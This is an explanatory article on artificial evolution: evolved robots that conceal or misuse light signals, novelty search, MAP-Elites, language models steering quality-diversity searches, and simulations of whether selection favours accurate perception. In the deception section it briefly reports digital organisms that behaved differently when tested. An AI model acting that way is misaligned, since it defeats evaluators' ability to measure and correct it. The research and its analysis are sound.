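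The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Selection against shining at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation requires, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. The researchers also cut the rates of mutation and crossover a hundredfold halfway through the run. Robots then shone at the food a third less often, which supports the role of mutation. The index did not fall, however, because fewer harmful mutations meant that more robots found the food, and their combined light revealed its location as much as before.

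Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never emitted light at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as average.

Some robots reportedly hid their light instead of switching it off. Lehman and colleagues write that the researchers had expected competing robots to stay dark, but that some still lit up after finding food and then drove behind the food source, out of the others' sight. They cite a personal communication, and neither the 2007 nor the 2009 article describes the behaviour, so it is unclear how many robots did this or whether it helped them. Robots that crowd around an object will also end up behind it by chance. Researchers could test whether selection favoured this position by comparing the robots with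 others whose lights do not work.

### Measuring signals from the receiver's side

How often robots use their lights does not show whether the lights help anyone. Mitri, Floreano and Keller demonstrated this in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, using groups of eight robots and always selecting the best individuals. They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, 42 of the 56 possible sender-receiver pairings are between clones, so relatedness is 0.75. They compared five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 runs of each.

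As relatedness rose, robots used their lights more at the food and less elsewhere, but their total use showed no significant trend. Populations that used their lights more scored higher if the robots were clones and lower if they were unrelated. Reliability, however, rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58) and was correlated with higher scores (0.84). The team measured it with almost the same index as before, but only at moments when a robot could see some blue.

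The team also evolved robots that could not see blue. These robots could still emit blue light, but none could respond to it, so there was no selection pressure for or against emitting it. In these populations, relatedness made no significant difference to the score. This supports the view that relatedness affected the other robots' scores through signalling, not because clones are better foragers in general.

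### Whether the robots deceived each other

Floreano and colleagues used the word "deceptive" because unrelated robots shone mostly away from the food, other robots still approached the light, and the groups scored lower than groups without lights. When Mitri reworked the article as a chapter of her thesis, she did not use the word for these results. After further analysis, she wrote that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but suppressed information. The original description proved more popular, and National Geographic covered the 2009 study under the headline "Robots evolve to deceive one another".

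The measure used in 2007 made concealment and false signals hard to tell apart. It was the share of time a robot shone at the food minus the share at the poison. A robot that shines 0% of the time at the food and 50% at the poison scores −0.5, as does one that shines 40% at the food and 90% at the poison. The first may only have stopped shining at the food, while the second has begun to signal falsely at the poison. The 2009 article reports each place separately and describes a general decline in shining that was greatest at the food, which fits concealment better.

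Lehman and colleagues, who include Mitri and Keller, nevertheless report that in some cases, when robots had evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, competitors evolved to shine blue light near the poison. They compare this with dishonest signalling in nature, but give no figures. It may have happened in some populations even if the average robot only turned its light off near the food.

Biologists often define deception by its effect rather than the sender's intent. In Mitri's version of this functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it. Great tits, for example, give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from a crowded food source, and a bird that did not hear the call would have kept eating. Mitri calls a signal unreliable, but not deceptive, if receivers do worse than they would with a random signal. Concealment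 is an even weaker claim, since a robot that turns off its light only withholds information.

The unrelated robots' lights were clearly unreliable in that they revealed less about the food than random lights did. It is less certain that they were functionally deceptive. In the relatedness experiments, unrelated robots that could see blue scored lower than those that could not, which seems to meet the definition. But Mitri traced the lower scores to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue. These robots averaged 0.01 points per step, compared with 0.29 for robots with the best response. The others did about equally well whether they mildly approached or mildly avoided the light, so most robots do not seem to have been misled.

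Her explanation may be incomplete. By her figures, leaving out the 2.3% would raise the average score by only about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% loss. The robots that could not see blue had also evolved separately, and may have differed in other ways. A more direct test would be to block the blue channel of one robot's camera in an evolved group and see whether that robot then finds more food.

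In everyday speech, deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something false. None of the experiments tested whether the robots met this intentional definition, and their design makes it very implausible that they did. A robot's light depended on a weighted sum of its current sensor readings, plus a trace of its last contact with food or poison that faded to about a third within a second. Its camera measured only the amounts of red and blue in four directions, so it could not detect a dark rival unless the rival blocked a light. It therefore could not adjust its signal to whether that rival was watching, let alone to what the rival believed.

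Selection can produce misleading behaviour without any intent to mislead. In the Lausanne experiments, robots that emitted light at the food attracted competitors and were pushed aside more often, so they scored fewer points and left fewer copies of their weights. The robots did not work out that their light attracted competitors. Selection also produced misleading behaviour in digital organisms, which behaved differently when they were being tested.

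## Searching for new behaviour instead of a goal, 2008 to the present

In the Lausanne experiments, as in most earlier ones, the unspecified trait was a side effect of selection for something else. In 2008 two researchers proposed a search that rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Later methods collect a good example of each kind of behaviour. All of these methods need a measure of how much two behaviours differ, and researchers have recently tried to spare the designer from having to choose one.

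### A car bred from an alien face

The idea came from Picbreeder, the image-breeding website, where visitors could start from an image that someone else had published. In 2007, according to Quanta Magazine (2019), the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley was playing with the site, which he and his students had built. As Lehman and colleagues tell the story, he was breeding from an image that resembled an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A few more choices produced a recognisable car.

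Stanley arrived at the car without aiming for it. Someone who wanted a car would have had little reason to start from an alien, or to keep a face because its eyes were slightly lower. Woolley and Stanley later asked, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden drawback. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution towards a single target fails even when the target is an image that Picbreeder's visitors have already bred, although it does better when the search also preserves variety.

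### The novelty score

Stanley and Joel Lehman turned the episode into an algorithm called novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, first described it. It works like an ordinary genetic algorithm, except that a measure of novelty replaces the fitness function. The researcher chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends its run. The novelty of a candidate *x* is then its average distance from the most similar behaviours so far:

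ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Here μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the *k* nearest behaviours, and dist is the chosen measure of difference. Suppose *k* is 3 and dist is the squared distance between the places where two robots stop. A robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. One that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200 and is far more likely to become a parent.

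The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates whose scores exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored. Novelty also declines because the descendants of a successful robot cluster around the same spot and lower one another's scores.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared the novelty score with an ordinary fitness score in two simulated mazes. The robot had six sensors for distances to walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The ordinary score was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the run. The novelty score used only the robot's final position, and the researchers checked separately whether any robot had reached the goal. In a third version, every robot received a random score. All three versions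 used the same algorithm as Picbreeder to evolve growing neural networks.

| Maze | Runs solved with novelty | Runs solved with fitness | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average before one reached the goal, compared with 56,000 for a fitness function that rewarded robots for getting closer to the goal. In the hard maze, the fitness function worked no better than choosing parents at random.

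### Why a goal can mislead a search

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal. A robot that drives into one earns a high fitness score but can improve only by going back. The correct route first leads away from the goal, so a robot that has mastered half of it scores lower than one stuck in a dead end and leaves fewer offspring. Selection therefore removes the intermediate steps that a solution needs. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive and compare them to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so that they have to push their fingers together first.

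The same difficulty can arise when a robot learns to walk. If the score rewards distance, the best early robots may be those that fall furthest forward, and falling further does not lead to walking. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling at first, but once the population has tried the easy ones, a robot must stay upright for a while to reach a new place. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, controllers evolved for novelty walked significantly further than those evolved for distance.

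Novelty search could in principle keep producing useless variations forever. In the mazes, the walls prevented this, because a robot had to steer around them to end up anywhere new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could count as novel just by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the fitness function solved it in 2 of 100, so neither method worked well.

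### MAP-Elites

A novelty score takes no account of quality. Methods that seek both quality and variety are known as quality diversity algorithms, and the standard example is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave the first detailed description. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few dimensions along which candidates can differ, then divides each dimension into ranges. The ranges form a grid of cells, and the algorithm tries to find the best candidate for each cell:

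1. Generate some random genotypes, test the candidates they produce, and find the cell to which each belongs.
2. Keep only the best candidate in each cell.
3. Choose an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
4. Test the new candidate and find its cell.
5. If that cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, put the new candidate there. Otherwise discard it.
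6. Return to the third step until the time runs out.

The following invented example sorts robots into six cells, using three ranges of height and two of weight. Performance is the robot's speed. The first four robots are random, and each later robot is a changed copy of the parent shown.

| Robot | Parent | Height | Weight | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | short | light | 3 | fills an empty cell |
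| B | – | short | light | 5 | replaces A |
| C | – | tall | heavy | 2 | fills an empty cell |
| D | – | medium | heavy | 4 | fills an empty cell |
| E | B | medium | light | 3 | fills an empty cell |
| F | D | tall | heavy | 6 | replaces C |
| G | E | medium | light | 2 | discarded |
| H | F | medium | heavy | 7 | replaces D |

The grid now contains four robots:

| Height | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
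| Short | B, speed 5 | empty |
| Medium | E, speed 3 | H, speed 7 |
| Tall | empty | F, speed 6 |

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists three common measures of success. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a candidate, here 4 out of 6. The QD-score is the sum of the occupants' performance, here 5 + 3 + 7 + 6 = 21, compared with 11 after the first four robots. The third measure, maximum fitness, is the best occupant's performance, which has risen from 5 to 7.

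Robot E is slower than its parent but survives because it competes only with other light robots of medium height. The fastest robot, H, is heavy and of medium height, like its ancestor D, but H's parent was tall. A search restricted to heavy robots of medium height would have discarded that parent. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and it resembles the way an alien's face became a step towards a car. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

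Some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search fails to find one. Mouret and Clune reported that MAP-Elites tends to find a better overall solution than algorithms that search only for the best one, but they described their data as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

### A six-legged robot that recovers from damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot with 18 motors other ways of walking in case it broke. Each gait was described by 36 numbers. The algorithm scored gaits by walking speed and placed them in a map with six dimensions, one for each foot. Each dimension was the share of time that the foot touched the ground, recorded as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the map had 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells. After 40 million tests in a simulator, which took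 about two weeks on one computer, it contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

When the real robot is damaged, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result, without needing to identify the fault. If the gait is slow, the algorithm lowers its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. It then picks another, favouring gaits that are predicted to be fast or whose speed is uncertain. The trials end when a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed that the map still predicts.

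The researchers compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. Each figure for the adapted gait is the median of 40 trials.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait, metres per second | After adaptation, metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
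| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four cases of unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight attempts to find a working gait. A similar trial-and-error method that searched the 36 numbers directly, without the map, found none, so recovery depended on the variety of gaits stored in the map. When the robot lost a leg, the useful gaits were among those that had relied on that leg least. A search for the single fastest gait could have discarded them.

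One cell of the map required each of the simulated robot's six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution filled this cell, which the team had assumed would stay empty. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's feet could touch the ground before it flipped.

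The researchers had not planned elbow-walking, but they had indirectly asked for it by including every combination of foot contacts. Lehman and colleagues describe it as an unexpected but valid solution. The gait fitted the cell because the dimensions recorded only whether the feet touched the ground, not whether the rest of the leg did.

MAP-Elites produced a similar surprise with a robot arm. Lehman and colleagues describe how a team led by Ecarlat looked for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its own base and swept the gripper across the table so fast that the collision forced the fingers open around the box, which let the arm carry it to many positions. The demand for variety may explain why this trick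 evolved, since an arm that grips the box firmly can reach many more positions than it can with a single push.

### Who decides what counts as different

The main objection to these methods is that the designer still has to choose which differences in behaviour matter, even though they no longer have to say what success looks like at every stage. Cully and colleagues chose foot contact, so two gaits with the same pattern of contact but different postures competed for one cell, and only the faster was kept. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged in 2011 that their measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, object that hand-made descriptions of behaviour confine the search to "predefined notions of diversity".

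The choice of how to describe behaviour does not always have to be precise. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at up to 200 moments instead of only at the end, and novelty search did about as well. It also worked when they divided the maze into a coarse grid and treated all positions in one square as identical, though it took about three times as long in the worst case, a grid of 16 squares. Cully and colleagues found broadly the same recovery from damage when they drew six behavioural dimensions at random from a list of 63.

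Novelty search can still often fail if the robots' behaviour is described poorly. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. That description treats a robot in a dead end the same as one on the correct route if both are equally far from the goal, so it can hide important steps towards a solution.

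One response is to let an algorithm find the dimensions. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes AURORA, a method that trains a neural network to compress the sensor data from the candidates found so far. The algorithm uses each candidate's compressed data as its description and looks for candidates whose descriptions are far apart. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis start instead from how often a controller brings an agent into each situation and what the agent does there. They convert these patterns into points and keep the few dimensions that capture the most important differences. In several simulated movement tasks, their method found diverse controllers without hand-made descriptions.

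The designer still supplies the sensors, the environment and the method of compression. A learned dimension is also harder to interpret than one chosen by hand, such as foot contact. It may measure differences irrelevant to the task, so the search could fill a map with ways for a robot to wave an unused arm.

### Language models as designers and judges

Another response is to have a language model choose the dimensions, since its training text contains much information about which differences people care about. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a task in ordinary language, such as "grasp the mug". The model wrote code for a test of success, three possible fitness functions and several descriptions of behaviour. Each description specified what to measure, such as the gripper's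 position, and when to measure it. The algorithm kept a separate grid for each description, and every candidate competed in all of them.

The researchers ran five trials of each of four simulated tasks: grasping a mug, sliding it, opening a drawer and turning on a tap. Their method found more successful movements than MAP-Elites with a description written by an expert. The comparison does not show that the model's descriptions are better, because the expert version had one grid and the model's version had several. The expert's dimensions captured useful differences between movements, but the grid filled slowly. Garrabé and colleagues expect that the expert version would eventually cover more of those differences in runs longer than 50 generations. People also chose the quantities that the model could measure and restricted the arm to straight-line movements.

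Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with Gemini 2.5, a Google model that can interpret images, which chose the parents. They gave it a brief explanation of the site but no goal. In each session it could start from scratch or continue from a published image. At first the model could publish at any time, but it published too soon, so the team required 20 generations before publication, slightly below the human average.

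The team compared the resulting collections with the first 2,000 sessions on the human site. To measure variety, they picked 100 representative images from each collection and calculated how large a circle around each one had to be for the circles together to cover the rest of the collection. A larger radius means a more varied collection. They measured variety once by visual appearance and once by the meaning of short captions.

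| Who chose the images | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with 25% random actions | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, with ten earlier steps in memory | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With standard settings, the model's collection was hardly more varied than one produced by random choice, although it came closer to depicting common objects. Adding a different personality description to each session's instructions brought the variety close to the human level. These figures measure how much the images differ, not whether people find the differences meaningful. Earle and colleagues found that the larger number of personalities also spread noisy, nondescript images through the collection.

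*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) compares these images to "fooling" images, which a neural network classifies with confidence but a person cannot recognise. In one run with a longer memory, all the top-rated images were soda-can lids seen from above, each rated the maximum of 5. Using a model's ratings can therefore fail in the same way as using a fitness function, because selection favours whatever the model rates highly, even if people would find it dull.

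The model also bred an image of a car, by a more predictable route than people took. Its published images went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. A similar lineage bred by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car. Earle and colleagues think that people take larger steps in meaning from one image to the next, but two lineages are too few to establish a general difference.

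*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that when agents rely on such models to judge what is interesting, those judgements are usually not compared with what people select. Earle and colleagues compared whole collections, which also reflect chance and the order in which images appeared. Giving people and the model the same sets of 15 images would show more directly where their choices differ.

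## Whether selection favours accurate perception, 2009 to the present

MAP-Elites depends on how someone divides behaviour into types. An agent also divides up its surroundings, by treating some situations as the same and others as different. Evolution can set these divisions, and they need not match the structure of the world. For example, the Sussex gantry robot found its triangle without recognising triangles in general.

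Vision scientists often assume that natural selection has made human perception largely veridical, meaning that it matches the structure of the world. On this view, animals that saw more accurately acted more successfully and left more offspring. Since 2009 the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman of the University of California, Irvine, and several colleagues have argued that selection instead favours perception that reflects how useful things are to the perceiver. They call this the interface theory of perception, by analogy with a computer desktop. A blue icon helps someone open or delete a file even though the file isn't blue, and the desktop is easier to use because it hides the computer's circuits.

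In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash give examples of perceptual shortcuts in nature. Male jewel beetles look for females by their glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases, and have swarmed around discarded beer bottles with the same features. Dragonflies find water by its horizontally polarised reflections, and sometimes lay their eggs on shiny tombstones. These shortcuts fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but that doesn't show that they beat accurate perception in familiar ones. Hoffman's group used simulations to compare the two directly.

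### Exact, ordered and tuned perception

The group defines a perceptual strategy as a function *P*: *W* → *X*, which assigns a perception in the set *X* to every state of the world in the set *W*. Suppose the world contains different amounts of water and an agent sees each amount as a colour. Three kinds of strategy matter in the simulations:

- An *exact* strategy gives every amount its own perception. The group calls this naive realism.
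- An *ordered* strategy may merge amounts but keeps them in order, so that every amount seen as red is smaller than every amount seen as green, or the reverse. This is a form of critical realism.
- A *tuned* strategy groups amounts by their value to the agent, and may show very small and very large amounts in the same colour. The group calls a strategy that breaks the order in this way a strict interface.

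Exact and ordered strategies both count as veridical. This is a low standard, since an agent that sees only red and green can meet it.

### A small game with invented numbers

An agent has to choose between two pools. Each contains 1 to 5 units of water, with every amount equally likely. Amounts from 1 to 5 are worth 0, 6, 10, 6 and 0 points respectively, because too little water is useless and too much is dangerous. If the agent sees both pools as the same colour, it picks one at random.

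| Agent | What it sees | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The amount in each pool | 6.48 |
| Tuned | Green for 2, 3 and 4, red for 1 and 5 | 6.16 |
| Ordered | Red for 1, green for 2 to 5 | 5.28 |

The tuned agent sees at least one green pool in 21 of the 25 equally likely pairs. Its green pools are worth (6 + 10 + 6)/3 = 7.33 points on average and its red pools are worth nothing, so it averages 21/25 × 7.33 = 6.16 points. The ordered agent sees at least one green pool in 24 of the 25 pairs, but its green pools include the dangerous ones with 5 units and are worth only 5.5 points on average. No other ordered division into two colours does better.

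The exact agent scores higher than the tuned agent when there is no penalty for seeing exact amounts. If seeing them deducts an extra 0.5 points per choice, the exact agent's average falls to 5.98, below the tuned agent's. With this penalty, if a population starts with equal numbers of the two agents and each leaves offspring in proportion to its points, tuned agents make up about 51% of the next generation and 95% after 100 generations.

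The result changes if the same payoffs rise with the amount of water: 0, 0, 6, 6 and 10. The best two-colour division is now red for amounts 1 and 2 and green for 3 to 5. It again earns 6.16 points, but it is both tuned and ordered, because more water never lowers the payoff.

### The interface games of 2010

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, used a similar game in which agents competed in pairs. Each pair faced three territories with random quantities of a resource, from 1 to 100. One agent chose a territory, and the other then chose from the remaining two. The population was infinite and everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else. The share *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of each strategy changed according to the replicator equation:

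rate of change of *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − φ)

Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strategy's average payoff against the current population and φ is the average payoff of all strategies. A strategy spreads while its average payoff is above φ.

In the simplest games, a larger quantity was always better. An exact agent, which saw precise quantities, competed with an ordered agent, which saw only whether a quantity was above or below a threshold. The ordered agent chose first, on the assumption that seeing less takes less time, and had less deducted from its score for information. It drove the exact agent to extinction at most thresholds, unless the deduction for information was very small. These games showed that coarse perception can beat detailed perception, but the coarse agent still saw the quantities in their true order.

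Mark and colleagues then made the payoff rise to a peak at 50 and fall again along a bell curve. An exact agent now competed with an ordered agent and a tuned agent, which each saw three colours. This table gives the average payoffs against a tuned opponent:

| Agent | Free information | Exact agent pays 10% of its average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Tuned | 61.77 | 61.38 |
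| Ordered | 59.05 | 58.66 |

The ranking was the same against the other two kinds of opponent. When nothing was deducted for information, the exact agent took over the population. The tuned agent won only when the exact agent's deductions exceeded about 4.3% of its payoff. With 30 territories instead of three, the threshold fell to 2.8%, and with 30 resources in each of three territories it fell to 0.5%.

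The researchers chose these penalties themselves. They penalised each agent for seeing the quantities and for storing the value of every quantity or colour it could distinguish. Under their formula, the exact agent's penalty was about sixteen times the tuned agent's. More than three quarters of that penalty was for storing the values of 100 separate quantities, so the exact agent lost mainly because of the penalty for memory. The formula penalised the ordered and tuned agents equally because each saw three colours, although the tuned agent had to distinguish more ranges of quantity. If a single threshold is easier for a nervous system to implement, the ordered agent would have an advantage that the game leaves out.

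Mark and colleagues wrote that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does, and cautioned that their findings might be an artefact of the particular simulations. In the 2015 article, Hoffman and colleagues also drew on later simulations and made a stronger claim, that realist strategies have a chance only when payoff rises or falls steadily with quantity. But in the 2010 game with free information, the exact agent won even though payoff rose and then fell.

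### A forager that evolves its own colours

In the interface games, the researchers supplied the competing strategies. To find out which strategies would evolve from a random start, Justin Mark adapted a genetic algorithm by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Her simulated robot, Robby, collects soda cans on a grid of 10 by 10 squares surrounded by a wall. He sees his own square and the four next to it, and each can be empty, contain a can or be part of the wall. That allows at most 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 situations. For each one, a gene specifies one of seven actions: step in one of four directions, step at random, stay put or pick up a can. In Mitchell's version, Robby's eyesight is fixed and only his actions evolve.

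Hoffman, Singh and Mark, in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, describe the new version with water instead of cans. Each square holds 0 to 10 units, and drinking it earns points as follows:

| Units of water | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Robby sees only red or green, not the number of units. Eleven extra genes each set the colour for one amount, which allows 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 mappings. These genes start with random values and evolve together with the genes for actions.

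After 500 generations, the skilled foragers all had one of two mappings. In one, 0, 1, 9 and 10 units looked red and 2 to 8 looked green. In the other, the colours were reversed. Neither colour is better in itself, so chance determined which mapping a population evolved. With either mapping, Robby evolved to drink from squares in the colour that stood for 2 to 8 units.

This result depends on the payoffs. Under the evolved mapping, squares in the good colour are worth 6.6 points on average and the others 0.5. Hoffman and colleagues contrast it with an ordered mapping that splits the quantities evenly, into 0–5 and 6–10 units. They say this would give Robby no information about payoffs, which is only roughly true, since the two groups average 4.8 and 3.8 points. An ordered split into 0–1 and 2–10 units would be much more useful, with averages of 0.5 and 5.2. The evolved mapping is better still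 because it also marks 9 and 10 units as bad.

Hoffman and colleagues report the evolved forager only for this payoff function. If points rose steadily with the amount of water, the best way to separate good squares from bad ones would also separate large amounts from small ones, as in the small game. The evolved colours should then be ordered, but confirming this would require an experiment.

In a further version, Robby could evolve to see in fewer directions and turn to look around, and he lost points for each direction he could see. As the researchers raised this penalty, he evolved to see in fewer directions.

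### Whether the colours are perceptions or choices

Robby's score depends on what he does, so selection acts on his colours and his actions together. The 2013 article treats perception, decision and action as three steps that evolve jointly. With only two colours, however, much of the decision has to happen during perception. Once Robby sees 1 unit and 9 units as the same red, no later step can treat them differently. One could reasonably describe green as a judgement that a square is worth drinking from, rather than a perception of how much water it holds.

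The exact agent in the interface games perceives the quantity, then looks up its value. It uses the same payoffs as the tuned agent and does better when there is no penalty for gathering information. The limit of two colours therefore matters as much in Robby's case as that penalty does in the games. In effect, the limit puts an infinite penalty on a third colour. A better test of whether selection favours tuned perception would let the number of colours evolve under different penalties for adding colours.

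The philosopher Jonathan Cohen raised a related objection, that the tuned colours are veridical because they accurately represent payoffs. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, replied that a payoff depends on the organism as well as the world, and disappears without the organism. For example, a pile of dung is valuable to a hungry fly but not to a hungry human.

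They also claimed that selection pushes perception towards carrying no information about the state of the world. The evolved forager doesn't support that. If all eleven amounts of water are equally common, Robby's colours carry 0.95 bits of information about the amount, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two colours. Dividing the amounts as evenly as possible into small and large would give 0.99 bits. Robby's colours carry almost as much information, but they distinguish moderate amounts from extreme ones instead of small from large.

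### How often payoffs rise and fall

In another commentary, Jacob Feldman pointed out that the games separated truth from fitness by design, so fitness was bound to win. Hoffman and colleagues replied that payoffs which rise and fall are very common, because animals have to keep salt, water, heat and many other conditions within limits. They also argued mathematically that the proportion of all possible payoff functions that only rise or only fall is zero.

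The biological argument is stronger than the mathematical one, which treats every possible payoff function as equally likely, because nature doesn't draw payoffs at random. But an animal may live mostly on one side of a payoff peak. A desert mouse that rarely meets too much water could do well with ordered perception, even though enough water would drown it.

The vision scientist Barton Anderson used the example of salt to argue against the theory. A cook who tastes only that a dish is bad doesn't know whether to add salt or dilute it. An animal that has to keep its salt level steady faces the same problem, so Anderson argued that its perception should track the amount of salt. Hoffman and colleagues answered that the animal can try an action, notice whether things improve, and continue or reverse course.

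Their answer shows that tuned perception can be enough, but not that it would outcompete accurate perception. An animal that can tell too much water from too little avoids the wrong first step, and this benefit could outweigh some loss of fitness from gathering the information. Robby never faced the problem because he could only drink the water or leave it. Giving him actions that add or remove water would test Anderson's argument.

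### An agent that has to turn its head

Robby sees the neighbouring squares without having to act. In *Modelling natural selection to understand evolution of perceptual veridicality*, Kolenik replicated the experiment and then added a sensorimotor loop, so that what the agent sees depends on how it has moved. The new agent sees only the square it stands on and the one it faces. At each step it looks at these squares, acts, then chooses which way to turn. The genetic algorithm evolves the turns along with the other actions.

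The loop did not change which colours evolved. In both the replication and the new model, the agents grouped very small and very large amounts together. The new agents did become expert foragers in fewer generations, even though they saw two squares at a time instead of five.

Kolenik also ran both models with colours that could not evolve. Agents with tuned colours scored about the same with and without the loop, but agents with ordered colours scored much higher with it. This suggests that choosing where to look can partly make up for colours that suit the payoffs poorly, much as Beer's agent made up for coarse vision by sweeping from side to side. Kolenik presents the scores as graphs, without a statistical test or the number of runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

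### Agents whose goals change

Robby has one goal and one payoff function throughout his life. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested what happens when an agent has several goals. Their example is a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. If the frog sees fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, it can choose a good pool for its eggs but will often look for food in the wrong place.

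In the small game, adding a second goal makes an ordered division of the amounts better than the tuned colours. Suppose that half of the time the five amounts are worth 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0 points instead of 0, 6, 10, 6 and 0. The agent knows which payoffs apply and can change which colour it prefers, but it cannot change how it sees. The tuned colours score 6.16 for the original goal and 4.64 for the new one, an average of 5.40. An ordered division between 1–3 and 4–5 scores 4.96 for the original goal and 6.16 for the new one, an average of 5.56. No other division into two colours has a higher average.

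Berke and colleagues kept most of Mark's model, with eleven amounts of a resource and two colours. Each generation had 1,000 agents. In each of 100 rounds, the agents chose among 2 to 11 amounts under a payoff function drawn from a fixed set. They worked out which colour was worth more under the current payoffs and picked an amount of that colour. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total points, with occasional mutations. The researchers excluded payoffs that only rose or only fell as the amount increased, because colours tuned to those payoffs would follow the order of the amounts anyway.

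They ran 1,000 simulations for each of nine sets of payoff functions and counted how often an ordered mapping was the most common in the population after 1,500 generations:

| Payoff functions in the set | Simulations in which ordered colours prevailed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, Berke and colleagues largely reproduced the earlier result. The 8% mostly came from payoffs that were higher at one end, where the best colours happened to be ordered. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of agents in the last generation assigned five amounts to one colour and six to the other. Only about 1% of the possible mappings are ordered, so the starting populations were not biased towards them.

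Selection can favour ordered colours with only two goals, rather than thousands, if the goals differ enough. In further simulations, the researchers varied the overlap between two payoff functions. Ordered colours prevailed in 10% of simulations when the functions were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth.

These results depend on agents seeing the same colours whatever they are trying to do. If an agent's colours could change with its goal, it could use a separate mapping tuned to each goal. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision is largely fixed in this respect. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals influence perception, and present their conclusion as conditional.

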